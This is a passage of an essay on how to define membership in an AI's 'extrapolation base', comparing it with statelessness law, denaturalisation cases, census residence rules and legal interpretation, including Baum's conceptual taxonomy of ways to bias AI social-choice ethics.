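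Foundlings get better treatment. Under Article 2, a state must presume that a foundling discovered on its territory was born there to parents with its nationality, unless someone proves otherwise. The presumption has to cover both facts because citizenship depends on birthplace in Norland and on parentage in Westmark.

Grace Poe was found as a newborn in a church in Iloilo, in the Philippines, in 1968. She became a senator, and in 2016 she ran for president, an office open only to natural-born citizens. Philippine citizenship depends on descent, and her opponents argued that she couldn't prove that either of her parents was Filipino. The Philippines had not yet joined the 1961 treaty, but its Supreme Court let her run, partly because it considered the foundling rule a generally accepted principle of international law. The judges also cited government figures showing that more than 99% of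 children born in the country between 1965 and 1975 were Filipino, so a presumption against her would almost certainly have been wrong.

An extrapolation base could use a similar default. If the AI found a living human whom no other rule clearly covered, it would count that person as a member unless it had evidence to the contrary. It would need to do so at once, because someone who had to wait 18 years for membership might miss the only result that mattered.

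### How many people are stateless

UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) estimates that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025, 3% more than a year earlier. The figure includes people whose nationality is undetermined, and it comes from only 100 countries. Some countries that report nothing are known to have stateless populations, so the true number is probably much higher.

The figure also depends on how thoroughly officials count stateless people. The count in Bangladesh rose in 2025 largely because officials registered people who had arrived in earlier years. Governments also disagree about how to define statelessness. Latvia, for example, denies that its non-citizens are stateless.

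During 2025, 46,100 people acquired a nationality or had one confirmed. At that rate it would take almost a century to reach all 4.5 million, even if no more stateless children were born. The treaties don't bind countries that haven't joined them. UNHCR counts 82 parties to the 1961 treaty, fewer than half the number of UN members. The 1954 treaty has 98, according to *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons*, a list kept by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

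### Myanmar and the Rohingya

The 1961 treaty also forbids a state to take away someone's nationality if this would make them stateless, except for fraud or, if the state reserved the right when it joined, serious disloyalty. The person must have a fair hearing before a court or another independent body. Article 9 forbids taking away nationality on racial, ethnic, religious or political grounds, with no exceptions. Myanmar, Kuwait and India have not joined. The Dominican Republic signed in 1961, but *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, does not list it among the states that ratified.

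Myanmar's Citizenship Law of 1982 gives full citizenship to ethnic groups that had settled in the country before 1823, the year before Britain's first war with Burma. It names eight groups and lets the government decide which others qualify. The official list of 135 groups leaves out the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State. A Scottish surgeon, Francis Buchanan, reported in 1799 that Muslims long settled in the region called themselves "Rooinga", but the government calls the Rohingya Bengalis whose ancestors arrived during British rule. Because the government can decide which groups count, historical evidence does little to help a Rohingya applicant.

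The law also let existing citizens keep their citizenship, which should have protected many Rohingya. But from 1989, officials collected their old identity cards and mostly refused to issue new ones. They later gave many Rohingya temporary white cards, which let them vote in the 2010 election. The government cancelled these cards in 2015, before the next election. The Rohingya thus lost their citizenship gradually, through the way officials handled their documents, and many could not point to a decision that had taken it away.

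In August 2017, Myanmar's army began attacks that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. UNHCR counted about 1.8 million stateless Rohingya at the end of 2025, 41% of all the stateless people that countries reported. Around 1.2 million of them were refugees in Bangladesh.

### Dominicans who had "never" been citizens

Juliana Deguis was born in the Dominican Republic in 1984 to Haitian parents and had a Dominican birth certificate. When she applied for an identity card in 2008, officials confiscated the certificate. When she was born, the constitution gave citizenship to everyone born in the country except the children of diplomats and of foreigners "in transit". A 1939 regulation had treated transit as a stay of no more than ten days.

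In September 2013, the Constitutional Court ruled that Deguis's parents had been in transit because they never had legal residence. It ordered officials to search the birth registers back to 1929 for similar cases. A woman in her eighties could therefore learn that she had never been a citizen of the country where she had always lived. Estimates put the number of people affected at more than 200,000.

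After international protests, the Dominican congress passed Law 169-14 in 2014. It restored citizenship to about 61,000 people whose births were in the register. People born in the country whose births had never been registered had to enrol as foreigners and then apply for naturalization. Only 8,755 enrolled before the deadline. According to UNHCR, 799 people have been naturalized by this route, and 450 of them obtained birth certificates in 2025.

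The judges reasoned that Deguis had never acquired citizenship, so their ruling did not remove it. Italy's Constitutional Court reasoned in much the same way about emigrants' descendants whose citizenship had not yet been officially recognised. A ban on removing members therefore does little to protect them if someone can reinterpret the admission rule and apply the new reading to existing members. A designer would need to specify that any new reading applies only to future admissions.

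### Kuwait's revocations

Kuwait's government revokes citizenship openly. It began a large campaign in March 2024 and accelerated it after the emir suspended parliament that May. By May 2025, the news agency AFP had counted more than 37,000 people on the official revocation lists, in a country with about 1.5 million citizens. Revocations continued after that.

At least 26,000 of those people were women, most of whom had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. Kuwait doesn't allow dual nationality, so they had generally given up their previous nationality and were left with none. The government says it is removing people who obtained citizenship by fraud or kept a second nationality illegally. Even the 1961 treaty allows states to revoke citizenship for fraud, but many of the women had followed the rules in force when they applied.

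Kuwaiti courts have traditionally refused to review nationality decisions, which they class as acts of sovereignty. The government set up a committee in 2025 to hear complaints, but it answers to the government and is a poor substitute for a court, and there was no sitting parliament to object.

### Assam and the burden of proof

To get onto the updated National Register of Citizens in the Indian state of Assam, residents had to prove that they or an ancestor had been in India before 25 March 1971, the eve of Bangladesh's war of independence. Officials did not have to show that anyone was a foreigner. Someone relying on an ancestor needed one document, such as an old electoral roll, showing that the ancestor was in India before that date, and others proving each family link. This was especially hard for women who had married young, moved to another village, and had neither a birth certificate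 nor school records.

About 33 million people applied. The register that officials published on 31 August 2019 left out 1,906,657 of them, or nearly 6%. In some families, it included a father but left out his children.

Many of the people such a test excludes may be citizens, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 500,000 of 33 million applicants are not entitled to citizenship and the test excludes all of them, but 4% of the 32.5 million genuine citizens can't find the right papers. The test then also excludes 1.3 million citizens, who make up 72% of the people it excludes. When nearly everyone is entitled, even a low rate of missing documents can exclude more citizens than non-citizens.

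People left off the register can appeal to a Foreigners Tribunal, but the time limit starts only when they receive a formal rejection. As of late 2025, more than six years after the register was published, officials had not issued the rejections and the national government had not given the register legal effect, so the people excluded had neither confirmed citizenship nor a decision to appeal against. The state government also wanted to recheck parts of the register. Parliament replaced India's 1946 law on foreigners in 2025, but the new act still requires the individual to prove that they are not a foreigner.

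### Afroyim and the American limit

In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had no power to take a person's citizenship without their consent. Beys Afroyim, a painter born in Poland, became an American citizen in 1926, moved to Israel in 1950 and voted in an election there the next year. Under a 1940 act, Americans who voted in a foreign election lost their citizenship, so the State Department refused to renew his passport. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that free government was incompatible with a rule under which "a group of citizens temporarily in office can deprive another group of citizens" of their citizenship.

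The Court limited this protection in 1971, when it held that the Fourteenth Amendment does not protect people who were born abroad and became citizens at birth through a statute. In 1980, it held that the government must prove that a person who did something like voting abroad intended to give up their citizenship.

The government can also cancel a naturalization that someone obtained illegally or by deceit, but it must prove its case in court with clear and convincing evidence. In June 2025, the Justice Department told its lawyers to make such cases a priority. In December, The New York Times reported that immigration offices had been told to refer 100 to 200 possible cases a month, whereas the government had filed only about 120 since 2017. The standard of proof is the main obstacle to denaturalizing people in large numbers, and officials in Assam don't have to meet a comparable one.

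### Voting members out of the base

Black's worry applies to CEV, because Yudkowsky accepts that an extrapolated majority might vote a minority out of the base. Repeated votes, each passed by a large majority, could expel most of the original members. If 80% of the members expelled the other 20% in each of four rounds, only 41% of the original members would remain (0.8⁴).

Yudkowsky would not forbid this in advance. When a questioner objected that some rights hold whatever the majority thinks, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of such a right only from the people who believe in it. He asked whether the questioner would want to be subject to a small minority's idea of an inalienable right. He guesses that extrapolated humanity would itself write a bill of rights into whatever replaced the first process.

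If a first attempt fails, he is more willing to intervene and would consider extrapolating an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of exceptionally nice people, though he would be wary of more than about three attempts. Either change would replace the entire base with people who don't exist. This fits badly with his dislike, elsewhere in the essay, of giving wiser and kinder people more weight because it "smacks of disenfranchisement".

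The later fallback on Arbital is milder. If the project's contributors reject the first result, the fallback filters out only the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The justification is that anyone it excludes cannot consistently object, because if acting unilaterally is acceptable, the project may unilaterally leave them out.

This is a good answer to someone who really is ruthless, but not to someone whom the AI has misjudged. The test concerns what people would do in a position that almost none of them has held. The 1961 treaty lets a state make a disloyal citizen stateless only with evidence of what the person has actually done and a fair hearing. Yudkowsky himself suspects that a baby's wishes, extrapolated in isolation, might lack moral and social complexity, so the filter could also exclude some infants, who are among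 the powerless people Arbital's proposal is meant to include. The contributors don't have to pass the test before they vote, although their veto is the nearest thing to unchecked power in the procedure.

### Changing the result by changing the population

Members can also lose their place without any vote. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies the ways someone could bias an AI that follows a population's combined values. He defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values in the manipulator's favour, which can include good actions, such as the campaigns that won women the vote. He sorts the methods by which of the three basic decisions they affect (standing, measurement or aggregation) and by whether they act on the system's design or on the world it runs in.

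| Decision affected | Through the design | Once the rules are set |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: whose values count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement: how to find out their values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation: how to combine them | Gerrymander | None, because Baum treats any change to the method as a change of design |

If an AI counts only the values of living people, a group can get it to follow the group's own moral code by killing everyone who holds a different one. The AI would then find unanimous support for that code without malfunctioning. Baum adds that the rule provides no grounds for condemning the killing, since the dead no longer have standing and the AI has correctly counted everyone who does.

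Baum imagines two countries, one that spends its money on AI research and one that spends it on weapons. The first builds a very powerful AI and gives standing to every living human. The second then kills the first country's whole population, and the AI follows the wishes of the survivors. He acknowledges that laws against murder would deter most people, and that biasing the result would take killing on a scale that usually only states can manage. But control of such an AI might be valuable enough to tempt a state, and an attacker who miscalculated could cause a catastrophe for everyone, such as nuclear winter. This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that including everybody removes the motive to fight.

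Past killings have already changed the population. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of humanity without the genocide against them, and that they tend to value nature and future generations more than other populations do. Defining the base as "everyone now alive" leaves the effects of that violence in place. Correcting for them would be very hard, because imported diseases also killed enormous numbers of people and nobody knows how many descendants the victims would have had.

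A manipulator could add supporters instead of removing opponents. Governments have used birth policies and forced sterilisation to change the make-up of their populations, and anyone able to copy digital minds could do it much faster. Baum also points out that a single cyberattack might change the values of a whole population of mass-produced minds.

### The costs of a no-removal rule

American states and many other countries now bar murderers from inheriting from their victims. In 1882, a New York teenager, Elmer Palmer, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property and was thinking of changing his will. The statute on wills didn't mention murder, but in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) the state's highest court refused to let Palmer inherit.

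Applying this rule to an extrapolation base would mean taking away the killers' share. But in Baum's example the killing benefits everyone in the second country, including children and people who opposed the attack. It would be fairer to keep the victims in the base. If membership depends on being alive at noon on a past date, and nobody later loses their place, a murderer gains nothing by killing opponents. The reversible exit rule suggested earlier would have to change, because it would also suspend a murdered member's place.

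Keeping dead members would hardly affect the result if it were delayed by only a year or two, because about 60 million people die each year, less than 1% of humanity. After a century, though, most of the original members would be dead, and their wishes could outweigh those of the people who had to live with the outcome. A designer could limit the rule to the first result and leave the question of how long the dead keep their influence to later rounds.

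The AI would also need enough information to extrapolate the victims' wishes. A killer who destroyed their brains before the AI had modelled them would still partly succeed. The AI could estimate their wishes from records and from people who knew them, but it would have to guess more about an uncontacted tribe than about city residents who left diaries and emails.

A second drawback is that people with terrible wishes would stay in the extrapolation base. A 2023 addition to Arbital, which credits the point to Thomas Cederborg, shows how much damage they could do under one bargaining method. Suppose that the AI picks a random person to be dictator if negotiations fail, and that 99% of people would create a world worth 1 point to everyone else, while 1% would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of failure for an ordinary person is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01. An empty future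 worth 0 would be slightly better, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources merely for agreeing not to create hell.

Expelling the 1% would solve this, but so would a different fallback for failed negotiations. Yudkowsky accepts that the random dictator is a bad fallback. Changing it is safer than expulsion because nobody has to identify the 1%, and a mistaken or dishonest judge can't use the change to expel someone else. The fixed ban on extreme suffering proposed earlier would help for the same reason.

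The AI should still delete an entry if a clerk has listed the same woman twice or invented a man. The Dominican case shows why this power should cover only entries that match no separate person, and not real people whose admission someone now considers a mistake. Anyone who wants to delete an entry should have to prove that it is a duplicate or an invention, because the base is meant to include everyone and most people with poor documents will be entitled to their place, as in Assam.

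Yudkowsky's argument about one-way hatches supports a no-removal rule, though he would object that this rule is one of the rights he might get wrong. Members who wrongly keep someone can still outvote that person and reconsider later, but a person they wrongly expel has no vote on coming back. Each expulsion also makes the remaining members more alike and less likely to notice the mistake.

The argument against expulsion is weaker for new kinds of members. If nobody can ever be expelled, a digital mind stays a member even if its owner turns out to control its wishes. Probationary membership would reduce that risk, and the 1961 treaty already gives naturalized citizens less protection than others if they live abroad for many years. But Myanmar's 1982 law also has lesser grades of citizenship, which the government can revoke more easily. A probation for digital minds should therefore have a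 fixed end date and a test that existing members can't make harder once the probation has begun.

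## Census rules: counting everyone without deciding who belongs

The US census counts a stateless woman living in Chicago in the same way as her neighbours. Census takers need to find out where people live and whether they are already on the list, but can ignore their legal status. As a result, the people counted are not always the people citizenship law recognises as citizens. A foreign diplomat living in New York is counted, although a child born to her there would not be an American citizen. An American who has retired to Mexico is a citizen but is not counted.

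The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025) is the international standard for censuses. It lists several key features of a census, including counting people individually, covering everyone in a defined territory, and describing them all at the same point in time. Each country still has to decide what counts as being in its territory.

### Where people are and where they live

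The UN recognises two bases for a census, counting people where they are on census night or counting them where they usually live, even if they are away. A man from Sydney who spends census night in a Melbourne hotel is counted in Melbourne on the first basis and in Sydney on the second. A German tourist in the next room is counted in Australia only on the first.

Australia publishes both counts. Both are too low, according to *Making sense of population counts*, a guide from the Australian consultancy .id, because some people don't fill in the form and some residents are overseas. Statisticians therefore produce a third figure, the official population estimate, which adds an allowance for both groups.

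Either basis works well if every country uses it, but mixing them can leave people out, much as mixing birthplace and descent rules can leave a child stateless. Suppose Norland counts whoever is present and Westmark counts its usual residents. If a Norland resident is visiting Westmark on census night, neither country counts him, while both count a Westmark resident who is visiting Norland.

The United States has counted people at their usual residence since its first census in 1790. The 2020 criteria (Federal Register, 2018) define this as the place where a person "lives and sleeps most of the time". The Census Bureau applied this definition to harder cases as follows.

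| Person | Where the 2020 census counted them |
|---|---|
| College student in a dormitory | The dormitory |
| Boarding school pupil | The parents' home |
| Prisoner | The prison |
| Soldier on a temporary deployment abroad | The soldier's US home |
| Soldier stationed abroad | The home state, only for dividing seats in Congress |
| Other American living abroad | Nowhere |
| Foreign citizen living in the US | Their US home |
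| Foreign tourist | Nowhere |
| Person with no usual home | Wherever they were on Census Day |

The last row is a default rule that ensures no one in the country is left out of the count for lack of an address.

Some of these answers don't follow from the definition. Boarding school pupils sleep at school most of the time, but the bureau counts them with their parents because of their age and dependency. Until 1950, it also counted college students with their parents. In *Usual residence rule has been modified for other special populations*, Wagner (2003) cites that change in arguing for a similar one for prisoners.

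Of the 77,995 comments the bureau received on its 2020 criteria, 77,887 were about prisoners. Nearly all of these commenters wanted prisoners counted at their home addresses. Their main complaint was that counting prisoners in prison increases the political power of the places that hold them, although prisoners generally can't vote there. In Anamosa, Iowa, one city council ward contained about 1,300 prisoners and fewer than 60 other people. In 2005, a man won its seat with two write-in votes. The bureau kept its rule because prisoners live and sleep in prison, but it offered to help states that wanted to count them at their home addresses when drawing districts.

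### One seat at a time

The main constitutional purpose of the US census is to divide the 435 seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Each state gets one seat, and the other 385 go one at a time to the state with the highest score. A state with population P has a score of P/√(n(n − 1)) for its nth seat.

In 2020, Minnesota won the last of the 435 House seats. Its score for an eighth seat was 762,998, and New York's for a 27th was 762,994. New York, with a population of more than 20 million, would have won the seat if the census had counted 89 more people there.

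With margins this small, decisions about a few unusual groups can move a seat. For the 1990 census, the bureau assigned about 920,000 overseas federal personnel, nearly all of them military, to their home states, which shifted a seat from Massachusetts to Washington State. Massachusetts sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). It reasoned that "usual residence" could include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place", so someone serving abroad could still be counted in their home state.

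After the 2000 census, Utah missed a House seat by fewer than 900 people. About 11,000 of its residents were abroad as Mormon missionaries, and Utah argued that the bureau should count them as it counted soldiers abroad, but the courts rejected the argument. Utah then challenged imputation, which fills gaps in a count with estimates. When census takers could not find out whether a house was occupied or how many people lived there, the bureau copied the answer from a similar house nearby. This added about 1.2 million people nationally, increasing North Carolina's population by 0.4% and Utah's by 0.2%. Without imputation, Utah would have had the seat that went to North Carolina.

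The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that federal law barred statistical sampling in the count used to divide House seats. That decision blocked a plan to adjust the 2000 count, and the Census Bureau deleted its regulations for the plan in January 2026, according to The Census Project's *Rule Change on Releasing Decennial Census Population Information* (2026). But in *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the justices allowed imputation, which fills gaps in the count with estimates. Justice Stephen Breyer compared the bureau to a librarian counting books. A librarian who counts every tenth shelf and multiplies is sampling, he reasoned, but one who counts every shelf and estimates only the books missing from the gaps is still trying to count everything.

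### Who gets missed

After each census, the bureau interviews a separate sample of households and checks how many of those people the census counted. This method, called dual-system estimation, also estimates how many people both operations missed. Suppose the census correctly counts 900 people in a town. A later survey finds 500 residents, and 450 of them match census records. The census therefore seems to have reached 90% of the town, which implies a population of 900 ÷ 0.9, or 1,000.

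U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) reports these results from the follow-up survey:

| Group | Net error in the 2020 count |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |
| Hispanic people | −4.99% |
| Black people | −3.30% |
| Children under 5 | −2.79% |
| Renters | −1.48% |
| Homeowners | +0.43% |
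| Non-Hispanic White people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |

The national total was only 0.24% too low, which is within the survey's margin of error, but the census failed to count an estimated 18.8 million people correctly, or about one in 17. Duplicates and imputed people nearly offset those omissions in the national total but not within each group, and the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) finds that the gaps between groups had widened since 2010.

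Errors also varied by state. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight* (2022) reports overcounts of about 3.4% in New York and 3.8% in Minnesota. New York's error was more than 600,000 people, thousands of times larger than the 89 that decided the seat. The rule was precise and produced a definite winner, but the counts were far too inaccurate to show which state should have won.

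Dual-system estimation can miss the most isolated people because it assumes that someone the census missed is as likely as anyone else to appear in the survey. If the town has another 100 residents who hide from all officials, neither the census nor the survey finds them and the estimate remains 1,000. The bureau's other check, which uses birth and death records, puts the undercount of children under five at 5.4%, nearly double the survey's figure. This suggests that the survey misses some of the same people the census missed.

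### Being counted and being heard

A census can include someone without giving them a full share of influence. Under the original US Constitution, the census counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when dividing House seats among the states. A state with 300,000 free people and 200,000 enslaved people therefore counted as having 420,000 people, 40% more than its free population.

Enslaved people couldn't vote, so counting them gave more representation to the voters who held them in slavery. Counting them fully instead of as three-fifths would have increased that representation without helping them. Slaveholding states wanted the full count, while many northern delegates wanted to leave enslaved people out. The Fourteenth Amendment abolished the fraction in 1868. Southern states later blocked most of their Black citizens from voting but still counted them fully, which gave white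 voters more extra representation than the three-fifths rule had.

The Constitution also excluded "Indians not taxed", the tribal members whom the judges in *Elk v. Wilkins* regarded as outside the American political community. Until 1940, they did not count at all toward the division of House seats, according to *Why the 2030 Census May Not Live Up to the Previous Decennial* (Kermis and Wang Shawber, 2026).

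In *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016), two Texas voters asked the Supreme Court whether electoral districts should contain equal numbers of people or of eligible voters. Texas had used total population. The plaintiffs lived in districts with unusually many eligible voters, so each of their votes had less effect.

Suppose two districts have 100,000 residents each. The first has 80,000 eligible voters and the second has 40,000, because more of its residents are children or noncitizens. A vote in the second district then has twice the weight. Redrawing the boundary to move 25,000 residents, including 20,000 voters, from the first district to the second would give each 60,000 voters, but one representative would then serve 75,000 people and the other 125,000.

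The justices unanimously let Texas keep its districts. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that representatives serve everyone who lives in a district, and that children and other nonvoters have a stake in what their representatives do. The Court did not decide whether a state could equalise the number of voters in each district instead of the number of residents.

CEV would avoid the choice in *Evenwel* for anyone whose mind the AI can model. A two-year-old can't vote, so in Texas her weight goes to the adults around her, whose wishes may differ from hers. An AI could extrapolate the child's own wishes and give them that weight. Baum thinks excluding children might not matter much if their parents have standing, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. The history of the three-fifths clause is a reason not to rely on such representation when a group's interests conflict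 with those of the people who speak for it.

### The dispute over immigrants

In July 2020, President Trump issued a memorandum to exclude unauthorised immigrants from the numbers used to divide House seats among the states. That December, the Supreme Court ruled that it was too early to decide a challenge to the memorandum. The pandemic delayed the census results until after Trump had left office, and the Biden administration dropped the plan. In 2024, the House passed a bill to exclude all noncitizens, but it did not become law. Missouri sued in January 2026 to exclude unauthorised immigrants, then withdrew its case in September because the government had proposed excluding them (Schneider 2026, *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants*).

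That proposal, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), would exclude every noncitizen without a green card (a permanent residence permit). Those excluded would include international students, workers on temporary visas and recognised refugees, as well as people in the country unlawfully. Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) cites an estimate that about 16 million immigrants lack permanent status. According to an earlier estimate, excluding only unauthorised immigrants in 2020 could have moved three seats, from California, Florida and Texas to Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio.

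The bureau relies on *Franklin* to argue that if usual residence includes allegiance or an enduring tie, people without enough of either are not "true inhabitants" of a state. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, answers that the Constitution requires a count of the "whole number of persons in each State", and that every census since 1790 has counted people where they live, regardless of citizenship.

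*Franklin* only weakly supports the proposal. The Court used allegiance there to keep physically absent people in the count, and it said the Constitution permitted that choice but did not require it. Removing people who have lived in the same house in Houston for 20 years is a much larger step. It would also add a test of belonging to the count about ten weeks after the Court refused, in *Trump v. Barbara*, to make birthright citizenship depend on parents' domicile or a child's sole allegiance. William Frey, a demographer quoted in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), says the administration wants its own definition of "who are real Americans".

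The proposal would change the test for everyone else too. A person's usual residence would be where they "lawfully spent the greatest number of days" between 3 January and 1 April, and should match their tax records. A retired couple who spend November to March in Florida and the rest of the year in Ohio now count in Ohio, but would count in Florida under the new test. Anand, Jarosz and Dick (2026), in *Why Seemingly Arcane Process Changes to the Decennial Census Would be Catastrophic*, expect this to shift population from northern states to southern ones.

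In The Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule Risk the Accuracy* (2026), six former directors and acting directors of the bureau oppose the changes. They accept tax records as one source of evidence, but not as a test of where people live. Many people, especially children, don't appear in those records, and the address on a tax return may be a post office box or an accountant's office. In a trial using 2020 data, returns covering 5.2 million people arrived too late for the legal deadline. When records conflict with what a household reports, the directors want a further check rather than an override of the household's answer.

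The campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026) reports that the bureau received 149,928 comments by the 2 November deadline. Most opposed the rule, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), though 45 House Republicans wrote in support. In *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, Marcum (2026) expects the administration to adopt the rule with few changes and thinks a later administration is more likely than Congress to stop it. At the start of December 2026, the rule was still a proposal.

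The people in this dispute accept the phrase "usual residence" but disagree about what it includes. "Everyone now alive" leaves less room for such disagreement, since an AI doesn't need to ask whether a living person has strong enough ties to Earth. A designer should still avoid terms such as "member of society" or "inhabitant", which someone could later read as requiring allegiance.

### Counting eight billion people

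A worldwide extrapolation base needs only part of a census. Most of the American criteria settle *where* someone counts, which would not affect a prisoner's or a student's share of a single global base. The AI would still have to count each person exactly once, which means recognising when two countries' registers list the same migrant worker.

It would also need a precise cut-off. The US census counts babies born on or before Census Day and people who die on or after it. A baby born at 11 p.m. that day and a man who died at 1 a.m. both count, although they were never alive at the same time. This rule avoids arguments about the hour of a birth or death. Worldwide, though, a calendar date lasts 50 hours from its start in the first time zone to its end in the last, so a designer who uses a date or time should specify the time zone.

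Young children are probably the largest group that an AI would miss if it relied on records. Around 650 million people are under five, and UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million of them had no birth registration. A census that missed 5.4% of them, the American error rate, would still leave out about 35 million.

Uncontacted peoples are far fewer but much harder to count. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, reject visitors, and contact could kill them by exposing them to diseases they have no immunity to. Indian officials counting from boats recorded 39 people in 2001 and 15 in 2011, but nobody knows how much of the difference was a fall in population and how much was people hidden by trees. An AI might do better with satellite images or heat sensors, but it would probably still get a range instead of an exact number.

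Uncertainty about how many people are missing is less serious than uncertainty about what they want. To divide House seats, the Census Bureau only has to estimate how many people live at each address. CEV also needs a model of each person's mind, and copying a neighbour's model counts the neighbour's wishes twice.

Suppose a base has 100 members in two groups. The AI has modelled all 80 members of Group A, and 32 of them want a plan. All 20 members of Group B want it too, but the AI has modelled only 10 of them.

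- If the AI ignores the ten missing people, support is 42 out of 90, or 47%.
- If it gives them the average wishes of everyone it has modelled, support is still 47%, so including them has changed nothing.
- If it gives them the wishes of group B's other members, support is 52 out of 100, or 52%.

A change in a group's weight could affect CEV in the same way, even though CEV is not a simple majority vote. Imputation helps only if the AI copies from people who resemble the missing ones. It may give a reasonable guess for an unregistered baby in Lagos, whose relatives the AI can model. But the nearest people to the Sentinelese are settlers and officials on the other Andaman Islands, whose wishes for North Sentinel Island might be the opposite of theirs.

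A better policy for people like the Sentinelese would be to reserve their shares, at the high end of the estimated range, and use them only for wishes that almost every human has, such as not being killed or driven from home. This fits Yudkowsky's preference for requiring less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Reserved shares could go to their owners if the AI later learned enough to model them. Until then, the Sentinelese would have no say on anything more particular, but that seems better than giving their say to someone else.

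### Equal shares and other weights

A perfect count would not establish that everyone in it should have the same weight. A commenter on the Arbital page lists rival weightings, including by wealth and by giving shares to past or future people. He then imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and wanting to treat people decently. He could divide all resources equally or leave everyone with what they have. People would have fair objections to both, and he doesn't think there is a simple account of which is right.

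One reply is that a powerful AI would create so much wealth that nobody would need to fight over shares. The commenter accepts this for people who want ordinary, happy lives, but many people also care how the rest of the world turns out. If one person wants most of the universe left untouched and another wants it full of life, more wealth can't satisfy both.

Existing constitutions support the commenter's doubt that rival groups would naturally settle on equality. California has about 68 times as many people as Wyoming, but each has two US senators. Malta has roughly one member of the European Parliament for every 90,000 people, while Germany has one for nearly 900,000. Small states obtained these terms because they could refuse to join. The three-fifths clause came from the same kind of bargaining, in which delegates negotiated how much enslaved people would count without giving them any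 say. Weights set to prevent conflict will therefore tend to favor the groups most able to cause it.

Baum lists three reasons for consulting a whole society. The first is that designers may prefer not to work through ethical questions themselves, which doesn't favour any particular way of weighting people's views. The second, a procedural reason, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This favours equal weights if the AI affects everyone to a similar degree. The third is that a crowd may judge better than an individual, which could justify giving more weight to people with better judgment. But that would first require a standard for "better", and taking the standard from the crowd would be circular.

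Unequal weights also require a formula, and people can dispute or manipulate each part of it. For the contributors' vote on the first result, Arbital suggests weighting people by what they achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or what share of their possible contribution they made. Suppose a nurse gives the project £5,000, half her savings, and a billionaire gives £10 million, 1% of his fortune. Weighting by amount would give him 2,000 times her weight, while weighting by the share of what they could have given would give her 50 times his.

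Equal shares need no such formula, so there is less for anyone to manipulate. The AI still doesn't have to treat all wishes alike. In the parliamentary model that Arbital describes, members have equal bargaining power but can use more of it on the questions they care about most.

These are good reasons to prefer equal shares, but they don't fully answer the commenter, because an investor who expects to lose influence may still try to stop the project. The contributors' veto is a partial remedy. It gives the people who could block the AI protection from an outcome they would find intolerable, but no larger share in deciding what the AI does. Whether that would keep them cooperating depends on how much more they believe they could get by acting alone.

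## Whether the legal precedents carry over to an AI

Some lawyers and AI researchers now argue that AI developers should deliberately borrow from law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe three ways to do it. An AI could follow the content of the law, for instance by refusing to make fraudulent advertising claims because human advertisers may not make them. It could use judges' methods of interpretation when its own instructions are unclear. Designers could also copy legal structures, such as the rule that an agent must sometimes ask the client for clarification.

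Their main reason is legitimacy. In a democracy, legislators make law in public and courts test it in real disputes, whereas a company's staff write most of an AI's principles in private. They describe law as a "lower bound" because an AI that obeyed it would still need guidance on much that the law doesn't cover.

Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, focuses on interpretation. He compares an AI model to a judge because both extend past patterns to new cases. In an experiment he discusses, Anthropic's researchers gave a model one general principle, roughly to do what is good for humanity. The model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings, but the researchers warned that the AI had to interpret the phrase itself. Caputo would pair such principles with decided cases that show how they apply.

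Neither work offers a rule for who counts. Caputo asks whose values should guide a model and objects that a small elite now supplies them. In one experiment he describes, about 1,000 people helped write principles for an AI, and the majority's view prevailed where two groups disagreed. He worries about the outvoted minority and about how few people took part, but he doesn't say who should have been eligible.

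Kolt and colleagues come closest to the question when they ask which country's law an AI should follow. It could be the country where the system operates, where its servers are, or where its developer, its user or the people it affects are. An AI that took its list of members from local law would also adopt that law's exclusions, so in Myanmar it would leave out most Rohingya. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-designed AI would not comply with laws that support slavery or genocide, and they suggest international human rights as a check. That is sensible, but it means judging the local list by an outside standard, so law's methods for deciding membership are more useful here than any one country's list.

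### Clear cases and doubtful edges

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart used the example to argue that rules have a core of clear applications and a surrounding area of uncertainty. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied in 1958 with a counterexample in which local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but whoever wrote the rule probably wasn't thinking of memorials. Fuller concluded that wording alone never decides a case and that a judge has to ask what the rule is for.

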